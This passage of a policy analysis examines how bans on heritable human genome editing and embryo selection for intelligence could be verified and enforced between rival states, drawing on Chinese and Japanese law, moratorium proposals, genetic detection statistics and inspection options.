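The main binding treaty is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which bans heritable editing in the 29 countries that have ratified it. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and Germany have not. *Drawing a line* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) reports that a detailed re-examination upheld the ban, although some advocates of editing called it out of date. The Biological Weapons Convention has far more members, but it bans agents and toxins with no peaceful use, a description that hardly fits fertility treatment. It also has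 no formal verification system, as Yelena Biberman and Jonathan Moreno point out in The Hastings Center's *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race*.

### China after He Jiankui

He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, announced on 26 November 2018 that a Chinese couple had given birth to gene-edited twins. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. China's science ministry had banned the implantation of modified embryos in 2003 but set no punishments, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. The Library of Congress (2018) found that a clinic breaking the rules on assisted reproduction risked a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,300, and that the criminal code contained no specific offence. In 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

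China then made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, effective 1 March 2021. The maximum sentence is seven years, according to the National People's Congress' *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020). A July 2024 guideline also ruled out clinical research on heritable editing for now. Since May 2026, the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research* (2025) has governed trials and medical use of new biomedical technologies inside China. Officials were still closing gaps in oversight that spring. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) describes draft rules against institutions that had profited from experimental treatments.

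These changes should make another case like He Jiankui's less likely. The threat of prosecution may work, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*, though the article also calls for less extreme ways to restrain researchers. But the offence would do little to restrain the Chinese state. It applies only in serious circumstances, which may exclude an experiment the authorities have approved, and a government is unlikely to prosecute scientists for carrying out its own policy.

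### How Japan plans to enforce its ban

Japan's new law shows how hard it is to enforce a ban even at home. Earlier guidelines prohibited returning an edited embryo to the womb but carried no penalties, according to JST, the country's science and technology agency. Parliament passed a criminal ban in July 2026, partly because unexpected changes might pass to later generations. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *「ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律」の公布について（通知）* (2026), researchers who edit embryos must file a plan, wait up to 60 days before starting, and keep records. Officials may enter their laboratories and order them to stop.

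Those powers of inspection apply to people who have filed a plan, and someone who secretly edits embryos will not file one. Parliament saw this problem and attached a resolution, reproduced in the ministry's briefing *ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律について* (2026), which asks the government to set up a reporting line, share information between ministries and work with the police when necessary. Japan will therefore depend on informers to find a hidden project in its own territory. A foreign government would have no right to enter Japanese laboratories to look for one.

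### Proposals for moving beyond a ban

Three proposals would restrict heritable editing temporarily or permit it step by step, much like the staged limits some people want for AI.

In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on all clinical use of human germline editing. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, showed openly that the use was justified, and established that its society broadly agreed. Governments would commit to these terms voluntarily.

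A 2020 commission organised by American and British scientific academies set stricter scientific tests. Researchers would first have to show that they could edit human embryos precisely and reliably without unwanted changes. The first patients would be couples at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disease who had little or no other chance of having a healthy child related to both of them. Doctors would follow the children for years, and an international body would assess the results before anyone tried a new kind of use. The commission's report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (National Academies, 2020), also describes the oversight a country would need before starting, but it offers no pathway for enhancement.

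In 2025, cell and gene therapy societies, including ISCT, sought a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Scientific societies can only ask for a ban, though Towards Healthcare's *Global Ban on Heritable Human Genome Editing Announced by Leading Scientists* (2025) describes the moratorium as one. The societies mainly asked for a period of time, unlike the 2020 commission, which mainly asked for a set of results. ISCT thinks there is no hurry because heritable editing has no good medical use yet, faces political resistance and offers little profit. It also says a complete ban now would leave room for flexibility later.

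None of these plans was designed for a government that wants its citizens to be more intelligent than a rival's. Lander's notice period might still help, since a programme announced two years ahead would be less alarming than a sudden one. A proposal quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction* addresses rivalry directly, calling for a "Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty" to prevent a race in which countries or companies compete to produce the most capable children. The law professor Gary Marchant doubts that one set of international rules would suit every culture, and The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) summarises his case for several overlapping systems instead.

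China's 2024 guideline sets conditions close to Lander's, which provides some basis for agreement. The guideline would allow clinical research to be considered only after scientists had dealt with safety and effectiveness and there was "broad social consensus", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*. But officials in a country without free elections could declare a consensus whenever they chose.

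### Can a DNA test reveal selection?

A test on one child cannot show that the parents chose the embryo, because they could have had the same child by chance. Suppose inspectors know the genomes of both parents and use the same IQ predictor as the clinic. The best of ten embryos will score on average 1.54 standard deviations above the average expected for that couple's children, but about 6 per cent of unselected children also score at least that far above their expected average. If parents selected 2 per cent of all children this way, about seven in eight of the children with such high scores would be unselected.

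Selection is easier to detect in groups than in individual children. In a random sample of 10,000 families, selection of 2 per cent of the children would raise the average by about 0.03 standard deviations, three times the likely random error. If 5 per cent of births came from IVF and inspectors tested only those children, 40 per cent of them would have been selected, and a sample of 100 families would be enough to detect it. The result would not show whether the state had organised the selection or the parents had paid for it themselves.

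The inspectors would also need the genomes of thousands of parents and children. The Biden administration restricted bulk sales of Americans' genetic data to "countries of concern", so the United States would be very unlikely to give such data to Chinese inspectors. China would probably refuse to give its citizens' data to American inspectors too.

### Can it reveal editing?

Editing leaves better evidence if the parents' genomes are available. Every child has roughly 60 to 70 new mutations that neither parent carries, scattered almost at random across the genome. If geneticists list 10,000 places in the genome linked to intelligence, about one child in 4,000 will have a new mutation at one of them by chance. A child with new mutations at two or three of them has almost certainly been edited, provided the laboratory made no mistake and the parents are the genetic parents.

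Without the parents' genomes, investigators would be unable to tell a few careful edits from variants that many people inherit. Clumsy edits might be recognizable. He Jiankui's edits, for example, did not reproduce the natural variant he was trying to copy.

Large enhancements would be harder to hide than small ones. Scores on a genetic predictor that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ have a standard deviation of about 5 IQ points in the population. If dozens of edits raised an average child's score by 30 points, it would be nearly six standard deviations above the mean, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million births. Repeated selection in the laboratory would leave a similar sign. A government could avoid this by using variants that only its own geneticists knew about, but it would need very large secret studies to find them. DNA tests are therefore better at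 detecting gains large enough that they might affect the balance between states than gains of a few points, which would barely affect it.

### What inspectors could watch instead

ISCT notes that heritable editing requires an IVF laboratory, so inspectors know what kind of site to look for. But the United States and China each have hundreds of fertility clinics, and nearly all their work is legitimate.

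| What to monitor | What it might reveal | Cost to privacy and freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic records | How many embryos doctors test, and for which traits | High: officials would read patients' fertility histories |
| Suppliers | Fertility clinics buying gene-editing materials | Low for patients, but ordinary research creates many false leads |
| State programmes | Free IVF for chosen couples, or databases linking genes to test scores | Low if inspectors see budgets and totals, not names |
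| Papers and trial registers | New methods and planned trials | Very low, though a secret programme need not publish |

Public records have exposed one project. Journalists found He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies in a Chinese trial register in November 2018, but the twins had already been born.

A strict ban on selecting for intelligence would be the most intrusive limit to enforce. Parents can calculate an IQ score at home from data a clinic collected to check for disease, so the government would have to withhold that data or monitor how parents used it. A limit on state programmes would interfere much less with families. Governments could promise not to pay for enhancement, recruit couples for it or reward those who used it, while leaving private decisions to national law.

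In *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing*, Biberman objects to heavy surveillance because it would destroy the privacy and civil liberty it was meant to protect. She also considers whether a universal norm could make genetic weapons as repugnant as cannibalism. Such a norm is easier to imagine for weapons than for enhancement, since many parents would welcome a healthier or more intelligent child.

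### Metzl's border problem

A country that bans enhancement may still worry about travellers. Jamie Metzl's *The designer baby debate could start a war* describes a hypothetical state that wants no enhanced people in its population. It would have to test the DNA of everyone who entered, but could not recognise most enhanced people without a record of their genome from a few days after conception. It would have to give pregnancy tests to women returning from abroad, then try to guess whether their embryos had been altered. If it found an enhanced person, it would have to exile them, imprison them or forbid them to have children. Metzl thinks only a brutal police state could do all this.

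He sees three choices for such a country. It can accept that it may fall behind, give in and allow enhancement, or try to make other countries stop. The third option might begin with persuasion and an alliance, then move to sanctions and finally force. His example is a Central Asian country that sells aggressive embryo editing to foreigners and refuses to close its clinics. An attack on a weak country might be possible, but he asks whether the United States and China would be willing to fight each other over changes to the human species.

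A government concerned with the balance of power does not need a policy of genetic purity, though Metzl is right about what one would require. A few thousand citizens who go abroad for treatment will not endanger a rival, and if they come home their own country gains any benefit. Metzl also compares edited genes to gene drives in mosquitoes, which are genetic changes designed to pass to almost all offspring. Ordinary edits are not inherited at such high rates, so they will not usually spread through a population unless their carriers have more children than other people. A country could therefore ban the procedure at home and punish clinics that perform it, but leave travellers alone.

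### Red lines agreed among allies

In the Belfer Center brief, Davis and colleagues propose that the United States agree its ethical limits on military enhancement, such as ruling out heritable editing, with NATO, its Five Eyes intelligence partners and the other members of the Quad (Australia, India and Japan). To put pressure on rival governments, the allies could publicly shame states that crossed these limits, sanction those responsible and restrict biotechnology exports. Davis and colleagues think a full treaty may be premature, so they would start with allies and bring in Russia and China later.

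This plan is more practical than waiting for a global treaty. Chinese law already forbids implanting edited embryos, so Beijing might accept that limit if the allies presented it as a shared rule. It would be less likely to accept it if it saw the plan as another attempt at containment, and the brief that proposes it also recommends a surge in American spending on enhancement to stay ahead of China.

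The red lines also miss embryo selection, probably the first method a state would use, because it makes no inheritable edit and a civilian fertility programme is not military enhancement. Davis and colleagues suggest that allied intelligence agencies could jointly identify unethical foreign programmes, but say little about how the agencies would find a hidden one. Export controls might slow a small country but would do less to slow China, which has a large genomics industry of its own.

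### Could weak checks be good enough?

The best reply to these difficulties is that genetic enhancement takes decades to affect a country's power, so inspectors have time to find violations. Suppose five of a country's 500 clinics secretly edit embryos. Inspectors visit 50 clinics at random each year, and each visit to a guilty clinic has a one-in-five chance of exposing it. They would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year, but an 87 per cent chance over twenty years. An AI project could finish in months, before inspections at this rate were likely to find anything.

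If a country discovered a rival's enhancement programme after ten years, it would be ten years behind if it then started its own. No one could undo the enhancement, and punishing the children would be unjust. But the oldest children would be only about ten, so the country would have time to recruit scientists abroad, apply sanctions or find out whether the method worked. The argument that there would be time to respond is less convincing if fear of those children leads a government to rush its AI programme, because it might act on a rumour long before inspectors could establish whether the rumour was true.

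This delay makes intrusive inspections hard to justify for embryo selection. The likely gains are also small, and thorough checks would expose the medical records of many families. Heritable editing deserves closer attention because it might eventually produce much larger gains. National bans, trial registers, protection for whistleblowers and advance notice of any change in the law would give rivals a reasonable chance of detecting a large programme before it affected the strategic balance.

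Drugs and brain-computer interfaces leave less time to verify and enforce limits, since a soldier can take a pill today and a surgeon can fit an implant within months. Blood tests detect many drugs for only a few days after use. Most implants would show up on a scan, but armies are unlikely to let foreigners scan their soldiers. According to Davis and colleagues, countries lack a comprehensive system for monitoring even their own enhanced personnel once the technology is in use.
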